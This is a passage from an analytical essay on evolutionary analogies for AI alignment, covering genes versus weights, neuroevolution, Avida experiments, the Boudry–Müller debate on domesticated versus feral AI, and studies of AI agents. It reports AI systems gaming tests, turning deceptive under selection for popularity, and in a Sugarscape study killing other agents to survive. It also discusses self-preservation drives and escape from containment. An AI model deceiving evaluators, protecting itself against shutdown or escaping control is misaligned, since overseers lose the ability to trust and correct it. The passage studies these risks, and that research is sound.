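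*The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that evolution is not a person and has no goals for humans to depart from. That is true, but the weaker claim requires only that a process kept whatever did well on one measure and produced creatures that care about other things. The more serious objections concern how this happened.

### How genes differ from weights

Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, thinks that people have matched up the wrong things. He prefers this comparison:

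| In humans | In AI |
|---|---|
| The genome | The code that sets up and runs the training |
| Learning during a lifetime | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained network |

Evolution's counterpart in this comparison is the engineers who write the code. Gradient descent corresponds to what happens in a growing child's brain.

Genes cannot specify an adult's thoughts directly. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons with roughly 1,000 connections each, while the genome has about three billion letters, or about one for every 30,000 connections. Evolution therefore had to influence what people want indirectly, by shaping how they learn and what they find rewarding, whereas gradient descent adjusts a neural network's connections directly.

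Training also adjusts a neural network far more often than evolution adjusts a population's genes. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) supposes that a brain updates itself twice a second for a generation of 20 years. That makes about 1.2 billion updates, after which evolution makes one small change to the mix of genes in the population. Evolution can't correct a child who starts learning to want the wrong thing, whereas developers can correct a network throughout its training.

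Skeptics add that nobody in the Stone Age had a concept of genetic fitness, so nobody could value fitness for its own sake, and evolution could not favor people who did. Hubinger and colleagues had themselves made a similar argument. Early humans could see food and feel pain, but they saw nothing that revealed the existence of DNA, so evolution would have had to build in a desire to spread it from scratch.

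Pope also disputes the usual story that evolution trained humans in one environment and humans now live in another. A person alive today learned everything in the modern world. Stone Age and modern people are more like two networks trained on different data, so it is not surprising that they behave differently. The warehouse robot that follows light is a different kind of failure, because the same robot learned in one setting and then went wrong in another.

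These objections are strong, but they do not show that AI is safe. Byrnes was mainly predicting how people would build human-level AI. He expected engineers to write its learning algorithm themselves, as they had with every successful learning algorithm until then, rather than use an automated search to discover it. He had no idea which approach would be safer and expected very difficult inner alignment problems with both.

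His prediction also seems less likely to be right than it did in 2021. Language models can learn a new task from a few examples in their input without any change to their weights, and gradient descent, not an engineer, produced the procedure they use. Byrnes knew that GPT-3 could learn in this limited sense but doubted that it was the kind of learning human-level AI would need. The same approach has since produced much more capable systems.

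### Why frequent correction may not be enough

Frequent feedback helps only if it distinguishes the right goal from the wrong one. Suppose a warehouse robot is trained to go to the loading bay, which is always the brightest spot in the building. If the robot is learning to follow light instead, even a billion updates will not correct it, because both goals lead it to the same place. Which goal it learns depends on factors such as which is easier to represent.

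The worry also applies to Byrnes's version of the analogy. A taste for sugar served humans well until they used their intelligence to make ice cream plentiful. Similarly, the reward an engineer chooses for an AI system may stop making sense if the system or its users later change the world.

Pope prefers to compare AI training with how one person learns. People tend to value what they have found rewarding, and someone who grew up loving dogs is unlikely to want a future without them. But people do not simply pursue reward. Most would refuse to press a button that gave them endless pleasure and killed a member of their family. Their refusal is reassuring because the values they learned are good, but it also shows that a learner can end up caring about something other than the reward that trained it. The comparison therefore makes misplaced goals look less strange, but it does not make them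 look rare.

Newer training methods, which reward models for reaching the right answer after reasoning at length, have revived part of the original analogy. A commenter on Pope's essay suggested that this kind of training resembles evolution, with a long chain of reasoning in place of a lifetime. Another replied that they differ in two important ways. Training can adjust a model according to the content of its reasoning, whereas evolution cannot pass an animal's experiences to its offspring through genes. A model also starts each problem with everything it has already learned about human values, while a newborn starts almost from scratch. The first difference protects people only if the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer.

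Researchers now have better evidence than human history for some of these questions. AI agents trained by gradient descent cheat on tests, so researchers don't need examples from evolution to show that a flawed score produces bad behavior. They have less direct evidence about wrongly learned goals, although the language model that kept fetching useless keys in a maze may be a small example.

### Lessons from how genes shape brains

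Others think evolution is worth studying because it has often produced brains that help genes spread. For about 540 million years, it has been building brains that respond vastly faster than genes and take in far more information. An animal whose brain leads it toward predators or away from mates leaves no offspring, so the animals alive today mostly do what helps their genes spread. On this view, people who want to control superhuman AI should study how evolution achieved something similar.

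One suggestion is to avoid giving an AI system a single master goal. Animals have separate drives for food, safety, mating and parental care, and these often conflict, as when a gazelle wants to eat grass near a lion. A drive to maximize offspring would work badly, because the animal would find out too late whether it had succeeded. It cannot learn from its grandchildren that it chose a poor mate, and many insects die before their young hatch. Animals instead evolved preferences they can act on immediately. These preferences also had to be hard to satisfy with poor substitutes, much as a model's reward has to be hard to game.

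The record is less encouraging when the failures are included. Quadrillions of animals died because their brains rewarded the wrong things, as did many of Ackley and Littman's simulated agents. People cannot risk failing that often with powerful AI. However, the number of failures is weak evidence of how hard the problem is, since evolution solves even easy problems by trial and error. Having several drives also does not guarantee safety, because a system can satisfy all of them in an unwanted way. The suggestion is best treated as a hypothesis, which researchers could test by training agents with one reward or several and comparing what they do in unfamiliar settings.

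### When random mutation follows the gradient

The skeptics compare gradient descent with evolution that acts on genes. Many alife experiments have no separate layer of genes, because the algorithm directly mutates what it scores. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) proved that in a simple case of this kind, evolution amounts to a noisy form of gradient descent.

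They start with one network and a loss U, which is a number that measures its errors. Each round has three steps:

1. Add a small random number to every weight, drawn independently from a bell curve with mean zero and variance σ².
2. Measure ΔU, the change in the loss.
3. Keep the mutated network if the loss did not rise. If it did, keep the mutated network with probability e^(−βΔU), and otherwise return to the old one.

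Physicists call the third step the Metropolis rule. The number β sets how strict it is, with larger values rejecting more harmful mutations. When mutations are small, the average change in a weight xᵢ in one round is

−(βσ²/2) × ∂U/∂xᵢ,

where ∂U/∂xᵢ is the slope of the loss, or how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent changes each weight by minus the slope times a number called the learning rate. On average, then, mutation and selection do the same thing with a learning rate of βσ²/2. Individual runs scatter around this average because of random noise, with variance σ² per round.

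The formula follows from which mutations the rule rejects. Let εᵢ be the mutation to weight xᵢ. If the rule accepted every mutation, the average change in xᵢ would be zero, because increases and decreases would cancel. But the rule rejects a mutation that raises the loss by ΔU with a probability of about βΔU. The average change is therefore about −β times the average of εᵢΔU over all mutations, with those that don't raise the loss counted as zero.

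For small mutations, every mutation that raises the loss has a mirror image that lowers it by the same amount. Reversing a mutation flips the sign of both εᵢ and ΔU, so their product stays the same. The harmful mutations therefore contribute half of the average of εᵢΔU over all mutations. That average is σ² times the slope for weight i, because ΔU is roughly the sum of each weight's mutation times its slope, and mutations to different weights are independent. Multiplying half of the average by −β gives the formula.

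Suppose β is 1, σ is 0.01 and the slope stays at 2. The average change is then −0.0001 per round, while a typical mutation is 100 times as large, so a single round looks almost random. But after 10,000 rounds, the steady drift and the typical random scatter have both reached about 1. After 40,000 rounds, the drift is 4 and the scatter is only 2.

If the rule accepts no harmful mutations, the average step still points down the slope, but its length no longer depends on how steep the slope is. Whitelam and colleagues tested this version on a network with 7,489 weights. When they averaged 100 evolutionary runs, they got essentially the same network as gradient descent produced.

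The proof leaves out much of what makes alife interesting, including populations whose members interact, recombination between parents, changes to a network's structure, and large mutations. GenProg's deletion of the answer files was a single large edit, so the proof does not apply to it. The proof also requires the loss to be a fixed function of the network's own weights. Tierra had no such function, because a parasite's success depended on which hosts were nearby.

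The result counters the objection that random mutation and gradient descent have nothing in common. When a researcher scores candidates directly and changes them in small steps, failures of one method are reasonable evidence about the other. The result does not answer Byrnes and Pope's subtler objection, because the evolving networks do not learn during their lifetimes.

### Survival of the flattest

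An Avida experiment provides a more detailed comparison. In *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates*, Claus Wilke, Jia Lan Wang and colleagues (2001) tested whether the organism that copies itself fastest always wins. They evolved two populations from each of 40 different ancestors in identical environments, with one population mutating at four times the rate of the other. The populations evolved for 1,000 generations, according to a later review by two of the researchers.

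In 12 of the 40 pairs, the organism from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. These 12 pairs then competed at a range of mutation rates. The faster organism won at low rates, but in every pair the slower one won once the rate was high enough. The review *Evolution of mutational robustness* (Wilke and Adami, 2003) reports that in two of the pairs, the organism that lost at high rates had copied itself more than ten times as fast as the winner.

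Biologists picture fitness as a landscape in which neighboring points are genomes one mutation apart and height is the speed of reproduction. The fast organisms were on tall, narrow peaks, where most mutations made their offspring reproduce much more slowly. The slow ones were on lower, flatter peaks, where mutated offspring reproduced almost as fast as their parents.

Wilke and Adami give a simple model in which every mutation is either harmless or fatal. A strain's growth rate is then its copying speed times the share of its offspring that survive. Suppose strain A copies itself 1.5 times as fast as strain B, but only 10 percent of A's mutated offspring survive, against 20 percent of B's:

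| Share of offspring with a mutation | Growth rate of A | Growth rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.37 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.15 | 0.20 |

Strain B overtakes strain A when about 91 percent of offspring carry a mutation. This calculation uses nothing specific to Avida, and Tejero, Marín and Montero (2011) note in *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* that a general mathematical model of evolution predicts the same effect.

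The mutation rate at which the winner changes, however, depends partly on how the simulation is set up. Comas, Moya and González-Candelas (2005), in *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, reran the 12 contests under the original conditions and confirmed the result, with the winner changing at an average of 1.39 mutations per genome. When they varied the random priorities that Avida assigns at the start so that organisms do not all need processor time at once, the average rose to 2.05. For one organism the change came at 0.5 mutations per genome instead of about 3.5, and for another they found no clear pattern.

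In a different simulation, *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies* found that populations on steep peaks beat those on flat ones in every contest but one, in which the steep population could barely survive at the mutation rate used. A flat peak is an advantage only when mutations are frequent enough to seriously harm a population on a steep one.

### Flat valleys in neural networks

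Machine learning researchers use a similar picture turned upside down, in which training moves a network downhill toward low loss. A slight change in the weights raises the loss sharply in a narrow valley but makes little difference in a flat one. Training is noisy because developers usually calculate each update from a small random batch of examples, a method called stochastic gradient descent. According to an old hypothesis, this noise pushes networks out of narrow valleys and they settle in flat ones, where they perform better on new data.

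*Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) tested the idea on a network that reads handwritten digits, trained on batches of 50 images. At various points, the researchers copied the network and continued training the copy on the whole dataset at once. This removed the noise, so the copy slid into the nearest valley. Early in training, the noise tended to move the network toward valleys that were flatter and gave better results on new images.

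Critics point out that flatness depends partly on how one writes down the network. For example, a network might multiply a positive input by one weight and then by another. Weights of 1 and 1 give the same output as weights of 10 and 0.1. But adding 0.1 to the second weight raises the output by 10 percent in the first version and doubles it in the second, so the first looks much flatter. A raw measurement of flatness therefore means little, though researchers can correct for this.

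In *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023) used evolutionary theory to propose a different reading. Biologists associate flat peaks with tolerance of errors, so flat valleys might show that a network has redundant ways of recognizing the same thing. The researchers trained networks on eight of the ten digits, then introduced the other two. Networks in flatter valleys coped better with corrupted images, but did no better on the new digits and learned them no faster.

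This does not directly contradict the 2026 result, which concerned new images of familiar digits. The flat and sharp networks in the 2023 study also differed in design and training, so flatness may not have caused the difference in robustness. Still, redundancy is closer to what happened in Avida, where a flat peak protected organisms from mutations but gave them no other advantage.

The mechanisms differ too. In Avida, two lineages compete until one dies out, whereas in ordinary training noise moves a single network around. The main lesson for alignment is modest. Noise can influence which of several equally good solutions a search settles on, even though nobody included this preference in the score. A flat valley does not guarantee a good goal, since a robot that follows light could be just as robust to small changes in its weights as one that looks for the loading bay.

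### Scale and human text

The organisms in those Avida contests had between 54 and 272 instructions. Large language models have many billions of weights, and random mutation becomes very inefficient at that size. In two dimensions, a random direction has a one in six chance of falling within 30 degrees of the best one, but in 100 dimensions the chance is less than one in 10³⁰.

By Whitelam and colleagues' formula, the average progress per round under the strictest rule is about 0.4σ, however many weights there are. But the total length of a mutation grows with the square root of the number of weights, so progress makes up about 4 percent of that length with 90 weights and about one part in 80,000 with a billion. Gradient descent, by contrast, moves straight down the slope.

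Evolution can improve a network without finding the single best direction. Kucharavy and colleagues trained a network of 9,854 weights by trying 20 random changes at each step, and after 800 steps the network identified more than 60 percent of the digits correctly. Around half of all random changes improve an untrained network, but nearly all of them harm a well-trained one. Gradient descent can follow slight improvements that random mutation would rarely find, so results from small evolving programs may understate how thoroughly it can exploit a flawed score.

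A system's starting point may matter more than its size. Ray's ancestor program could only copy itself, and Krcah's creatures had no concept of jumping. By contrast, a language model first learns to predict an enormous amount of human writing, and developers then adjust how it uses what it learned. Pope argues that current models get their values mostly from this data, and that using a different version of gradient descent would barely change how nice a model is.

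Training on human text considerably weakens one part of the analogy between evolution and neural network training. Stone Age people could not value genetic fitness because they had no concept of it, but a language model is trained on millions of descriptions of honesty and kindness before anyone starts rewarding it for them. A model can also follow an instruction not to cheat, at least some of the time.

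The same text also describes fraud, hacking and how people test AI. Ofria's organisms needed many generations to evolve a response to one fixed set of test inputs, whereas a model may recognize a test it has never seen because it has read about similar ones. A model learns both better and worse behavior from pretraining, and what developers reward afterward affects which it uses. Pope is more worried about models that repeatedly produce their own training data, which could gradually move them away from human values.

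### Which findings carry over

Some alife results need only a search that keeps whatever scores well. Others depend on rules that somebody chose for a simulated world. The following findings differ in how much reason they give to expect the same thing in trained networks:

| Finding | What it depends on | Relevance to trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Creatures that scored well by falling over | A flawed score and a search that can exploit it | High |
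| A program that deleted the answer files | A way for candidates to reach the scoring system | High for agents with such access |
| Organisms that halted during tests | Selection by a test that differs detectably from ordinary life | High if developers train or select models on test results |
| Robust organisms beating faster ones | Frequent harmful mutations | Partial, since noise plays a similar role |
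| Loss of abilities that earn no reward | Random mutations that damage whatever selection does not protect | Partial, and probably for other reasons |
| Parasites in Tierra | Programs that can run one another's code | Low for a single network |
| Shrinking genomes in Tierra | Equal processor time for programs of any length | Low |

The loss of unrewarded abilities is the most instructive case, because Whitelam and colleagues' formula shows that gradient descent and mutation affect unrewarded abilities differently. When a weight no longer affects the score, its slope is zero, so gradient descent leaves it alone, but mutation keeps changing it. With σ at 0.01, the weight typically drifts by about 1 over 10,000 rounds, which could easily destroy the ability it supported. The evaluation network in Ackley and Littman's agents could decay in this way while a good action network shielded it from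 selection.

Trained networks do lose abilities, but usually because training for one purpose overwrites weights that also serve another. Avida organisms keep an ability only if something continues to reward it, but developers of a neural network could also try to protect an ability by limiting changes to the weights that support it, without having to reward it on every task.

The distinction between evolution and training also matters less for systems that combine them. The language model inside the Darwin Gödel Machine was trained by gradient descent, but the system changes the code around the model by making edits and keeping or discarding them. Results from evolving programs apply directly to that code, although its mutations are informed edits by a language model rather than random changes.

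## Whether AI systems are bred by people or could evolve on their own

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people chose the benchmarks that largely determine which agents have offspring. Between 2024 and 2026, philosophers, biologists and AI researchers disagreed about how much protection this kind of control offers. Dogs and cattle may be the best guide to how AI will turn out if people decide which systems reproduce, but the parasites that evolved in Tierra may be a better guide if people lose that control.

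### The case that AI is domesticated

The dispute began when Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition between AI developers is a form of natural selection and will favor selfish systems. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich responded in *The Selfish Machine?* (posted in 2024, published in 2025). They accept his claim that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection. But dog breeding also meets these conditions and has produced many meek, obedient breeds, so meeting them does not by itself show that AI will become selfish.

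Boudry and Friederich draw on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree. He places every evolving population in a "Darwinian space" whose dimensions include how accurately individuals reproduce, how smoothly fitness changes between similar variants, and how much an individual's success depends on its own traits rather than luck. Some populations are only marginal cases of natural selection, such as empires, which grow at different rates but have no clear offspring, and most computer viruses, which copy themselves without mutating.

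Boudry and Friederich place AI development some distance from the clear cases:

| Feature | Clear case of natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of changes | Mutation and recombination | Largely deliberate design |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often large |
| Inheritance | From a few parents | From many lineages, as developers borrow from one another |
| Who chooses the survivors | Nobody | Developers, customers and regulators |

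They consider the last difference the most important. Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. AI easily meets the standard, because people decide which systems to develop and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself that competed in the wild. As long as people prefer obedient systems, a system that shows signs of wanting power is at a disadvantage.

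Domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. Boudry and Friederich claim only that breeding gives no reason to expect selfishness that the breeders did not select for.

Hendrycks thinks that competition will push companies to choose effective systems over safe ones. Boudry and Friederich reply that flying became much safer in a competitive market. Passengers care about safety, and an airline that neglects it can go out of business. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed the airline's security failures and led to legal settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate because it has so many uses and its own engineers do not fully understand it. The comparison also works best for failures that everyone can see, such as plane crashes,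 whereas a customer may never find out that an AI system gave bad advice.

### The exchange with Müller, Steels and Szathmáry

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry objected to this reasoning in their April 2026 paper on evolvable AI. Boudry quoted and answered their objections in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. He published a condensed version as a commentary in PNAS, where the three researchers replied on July 2. Boudry responded to their reply in *What Does AI Want?*.

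The three doubt that anyone controls the breeding. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, many users and competitors can copy and modify the model cheaply, and each may favor different traits. They think this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry replies that dogs and medieval crops also had thousands of uncoordinated breeders. Breeders' varied tastes produced many kinds of dog, and he thinks varied tastes also make it less likely that AI will converge on one selfish type.

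This is a good answer for traits on which breeders disagree, but some preferences are nearly universal. If a thousand companies all select for cheaper systems, they may all get the same side effects.

Müller and his co-authors also point out that selection continues after a company releases an obedient model. Platforms may favor versions that hold people's attention, and attackers may favor versions that evade filters. Boudry calls this breeding by people with bad aims and compares it to tobacco companies designing cigarettes to be addictive.

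Boudry also answers the objection that breeding AI for intelligence, unlike breeding cows for milk, may help it escape. He points out that chess computers have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. However, a chess computer can only choose moves, while a coding agent that gets better at its job also gets better at finding weaknesses in software, including software meant to contain it. Boudry is right that ability does not create a motive to escape, but it makes escape easier for a system that has such a motive.

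In their July reply, Müller and colleagues stood by their warning that behavioral tests can miss rare failures. Boudry responds that dog breeders selected for visible traits for thousands of years without knowing about genes. That is true, but breeders' mistakes came one litter at a time, whereas a developer can distribute the same hidden fault to millions of users in a day.

The two sides also disagree about deception. Boudry and Friederich argued that a system would hide its selfishness from breeders only if it was already selfish, so deception could not explain how the selfishness arose. But Ofria's organisms evolved to look slow in his tests without any motive to deceive, even though he was trying to control which ones survived. Boudry accepts that evolution can produce deception without intent. He sees no sign of it in AI, because developers retrain models that seem deceptive, but this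 retraining deals only with the deception that developers detect.

Boudry adds that a language model in use has nothing to gain from deceiving anyone, because its future copies do not depend on whether it succeeds. That may be true of a single conversation, but less so of training and testing, where developers keep the versions that make a good impression.

Finally, the two sides disagree about how to act under uncertainty. Müller and his co-authors invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious harm. Boudry objects that the principle leaves out the harm of going without a technology. He blames it for the use of fossil fuels in place of nuclear power and for delays to a COVID vaccine. He would still apply it to catastrophic and irreversible risks, so this disagreement matters more for broad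 limits on AI than for a ban on self-replicating agents.

### Breeding with unintended results

Boudry's answers rely on the idea that breeding reflects what somebody wanted. Darwin described "unconscious selection", in which people change a breed by favoring certain animals, without planning the result. Two experiments suggest that markets could change AI in much the same way.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories. A model wrote two versions of each text, and an audience of 20 simulated people chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that most of the audience preferred. In a method they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience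 would think of each version.

El and Zou then had GPT-4o check the models' messages for false claims. These are the results for text feedback:

| Task | Model | Contests won against the original model | False messages before training | False messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
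| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False messages became more common in five of the six cases. In one sales pitch, the trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. El and Zou showed pitches from the original and trained Llama models to real people, who preferred the trained model's pitch in 56.2 percent of 925 comparisons.

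Most of the increases were only a percentage point or two, and Llama's social media posts became more accurate. The abstract makes the trade-off look clearer than it was. It pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with a rise in disinformation from a different model, Qwen.

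Even so, the experiment is a problem for Boudry's comparison with tobacco companies. El and Zou told the models to stay truthful and selected only for popularity, so nobody was breeding them to lie. But the models misled people to win their approval, not to preserve themselves. The experiment shows that breeding can make AI less honest, which is a different danger from the selfishness that Hendrycks predicts.

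*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that came closer to evolution. Each market contained 20 agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave. In every round, all the agents received the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), and earned 100 units for any answer. An agent went bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, and a new agent replaced it. The new agent's prompt was a reworded copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors.

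One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, so an agent had to be right 80 percent of the time to break even. The other ignored errors but charged one unit for each token, a word or part of a word, that an agent wrote. An agent that started with 1,000 units and wrote 309 tokens per problem, the average at the start, lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth. In a third condition, the researchers replaced agents at random. The averages over ten runs were:

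| Condition | Correct answers, round 1 | Correct answers, round 25 | Tokens per problem, round 1 | Tokens per problem, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

In the market where tokens cost money, prompts with phrases like "Silence is mandatory" spread because they stopped Claude from writing out its working, though Claude usually got the answer wrong without it. The agents could not have planned this, because they had no memory, received no feedback and did not know that they could go bankrupt. In eight of the ten runs of that market, all the final agents descended from a single founder.

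The improvement under random replacement was not statistically significant, but it may mean that Claude tends to make prompts more thorough when it rewords them. If so, selection for cheapness overcame that tendency.

The researchers set the prices and controlled reproduction, so this was still breeding, but it produced agents that no customer would want. This is fairly simple to fix for arithmetic, because customers can check the answers and refuse to pay for wrong ones, but much harder for work that customers cannot check.

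*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their successors, while people decide how much computing power each system's descendants receive. This amount is the system's fitness. Fitness need not rise, because a system may design worse successors. Harris proves that fitness approaches the highest reachable value if it has an upper limit and every system has at least some minimum chance of leaving a line of exact copies. If deceiving evaluators adds to fitness on top of real ability, the systems that come to dominate are both capable and deceptive.

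Suppose evaluators allocate computing power to AI systems in proportion to their ratings. Honest systems get a rating of 8. Deceptive systems get a 10, but 3 of those points come from misleading the evaluators. The deceptive systems are less capable, but their numbers grow 25 percent faster per generation. If each system designs only successors of its own type, the deceptive systems go from 1 percent of the population to a majority in 21 generations.

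Boudry and Friederich had written that nobody had given a compelling reason to expect deception to build up over generations. Harris's model provides one, and it applies even when people fully control reproduction. The model does not show that deception earns higher ratings in practice, and developers would have many chances to notice it over 21 generations. Harris suggests rewarding performance on objective tasks rather than relying on human judgment. This would help against flattery, but objective tests can also be gamed, as when GenProg got a perfect score on one by deleting the answers.

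People might also let AI systems choose their own successors. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) models this case, which it calls agent-directed evolution, and finds that it can be faster than evolution in which offspring only inherit what their parents learned. Boudry and Friederich argue that such evolution would not be blind, because an intelligent system would plan its successors. This is reassuring only if the system plans them for people's benefit, so human control matters more here than whether selection is blind.

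### Computer viruses as a precedent

Boudry considers computer viruses the closest thing to feral AI, meaning AI that has escaped human control and reproduces by itself. Defenders have always caught up with new viruses long before every computer was infected, and he expects a similar arms race with feral AI, in which well-behaved AI systems would help hunt down the feral ones. He adds that parasites almost never wipe out their hosts.

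This record is reassuring about defenders, but it says little about evolution, because human programmers write most of the improvements in viruses.

The comparison with parasites is weaker. Parasites that wiped out their hosts usually died out with them, so the parasites alive today are the ones whose hosts survived. A parasite can also do terrible harm without causing extinction. Boudry acknowledges that humans are an exception, since they drove many large animals to extinction, but notes that those animals had no intelligent allies, whereas people would have help from domesticated AI. That defense works only if people can tell which of their AI systems are reliable.

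AI systems that escaped might keep much of their training at first. A commenter on Boudry's essay points out that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because their ancestors were pets. The AI systems would lose that training over time if more ruthless copies spread faster.

### Common ground and thresholds

The two sides agree more than their exchange suggests. Both consider blind selection among AI systems more dangerous than breeding. Boudry also supports Müller and his co-authors' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. He thinks somebody will probably release such agents eventually, by accident or on purpose, and that they would be very hard to eradicate.

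They disagree mainly about how soon this could happen and how bad it would be. Müller and his co-authors asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment", after the city where COVID-19 was first identified. Boudry objected that the COVID virus came from a lineage with a very long history of natural selection in wild animals, whereas AI has always been domesticated. Müller and his co-authors replied that they had meant the comparison differently, because scientists knew before the pandemic how a new disease could reach people, and governments could have done more to prevent it.

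Rana and Singh, whose letter to PNAS appeared eight days after that reply, want regulators to ask of any AI system, "Can this system become a lineage?" They cite Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its own prompt, memory and skills during a single run. Besides records of each system's ancestry, they propose that developers:

- give each approved version a digital signature that they can revoke;
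- run agents in isolated environments;
- have someone independent log high-risk actions;
- test whether the system still accepts being shut down in unfamiliar conditions.

The signatures would be especially useful because they would let a computer's owner distinguish approved copies from unauthorized ones. They would not stop a copy from running on a computer whose owner did not check them.

A measurable threshold could also use the average number of unauthorized copies that each unauthorized copy makes. Regulators could estimate this much as epidemiologists estimate how many people each patient infects. With an average of 0.8, ten copies would dwindle to about one after ten generations, while with 1.2 they would grow to about 62. An average below one limits the time each lineage has to produce a variant that spreads faster, but it does not prevent evolution, because such a variant could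 still appear.

### Why an AI system might protect itself

Behind the dispute is the question of whether only blind selection could give AI systems a drive to preserve themselves. Boudry thinks that such a drive has to be programmed in or evolve over thousands of generations. Other researchers have proposed ways in which AI systems could come to protect themselves much sooner. The main explanations are:

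- **Selection:** systems that avoid deletion leave more copies, so the tendency spreads. In lecture slides, Hendrycks (2024) describes self-preservation, deception and power-seeking as useful for spreading information.
- **Means to a goal:** a system works out that it cannot finish its task if someone switches it off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it as "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead."
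- **Imitation:** a language model continues a text as a person might, and people in danger usually try to survive.

Boudry finds the argument about means to a goal weak and speculative, and he and Friederich leave it out of their paper. But he uses imitation himself to explain why language models sometimes produce deceptive or threatening text. A model in a story about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would say, just as it will declare its love in a romance.

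These explanations predict self-protection in different circumstances. If selection is responsible, self-protection should become more common over generations when systems that resist deletion leave more copies. If the system is reasoning about how to complete its task, it should protect itself only when staying on helps. If it is imitating people, its behavior should depend on how much its situation reads like a struggle for survival.

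### Language models in a struggle for food

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language models in a world based on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple agents compete for resources. The agents live on a 30-by-30 grid and die if they run out of energy. Moving uses two units of energy and staying put uses one, while each source of food provides 50. Agents can send messages, share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill a nearby agent and take its energy. The prompt described these rules but gave the agents no goal.

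When food was plentiful, agents running on GPT-4o-mini reproduced without being told to, and their numbers grew exponentially. This is weak evidence of a drive to reproduce, because the prompt listed reproduction as one of only a few possible actions.

To study scarcity, the researchers placed two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. An agent that stayed still had about 20 steps to live, and killing its neighbor would roughly double that. The researchers repeated the test with one extra sentence telling the agents they were players in a simulation game.

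In another experiment, agents had to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps. One version had a safe route, while in the other the agents had to cross poison that, according to the prompt, would soon kill them. The table shows how often each model attacked its neighbor and how often it complied with the order to fetch the treasure:

| Model | Attacked, ordinary prompt | Attacked, "game" prompt | Complied, safe route | Complied, poisoned route |
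|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

Five of the eight models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku instead shared its energy in 83 percent of trials with the ordinary prompt. Before attacking, one agent apologized to its victim, writing, "I need energy to survive."

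Every figure in the table is a multiple of one-sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials with the ordinary prompt and in one of six with the game prompt. If the wording made no difference and the six attacks fell at random among the twelve trials, a split at least this uneven would happen about 8 percent of the time. The results show that some models sometimes kill to survive in this world, but there are too few trials to rank the models.

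Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models were more aggressive, and that this problem may grow as AI becomes more sophisticated, but their figures give little support for that. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, and both always complied when the route was poisoned.

The experiment rules out selection within that world as the cause of the aggression, because the two agents in the scarcity test had no ancestors there. It is harder to tell whether the agents were imitating or reasoning that survival was a means to a goal. They had no assigned task that survival could serve, which favors imitation, though a model might have treated staying alive as the aim.

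GPT-4o's response to the extra sentence is also evidence for imitation, if the difference is real. Telling the model it was in a game changed the kind of situation the text seemed to describe, but not the rules or the energy at stake. A survival instinct that mostly disappears after one sentence is not very deep. Masumori and Ikegami draw nearly the opposite conclusion, taking the drop in attacks as a sign that GPT-4o may have had a genuine survival instinct.

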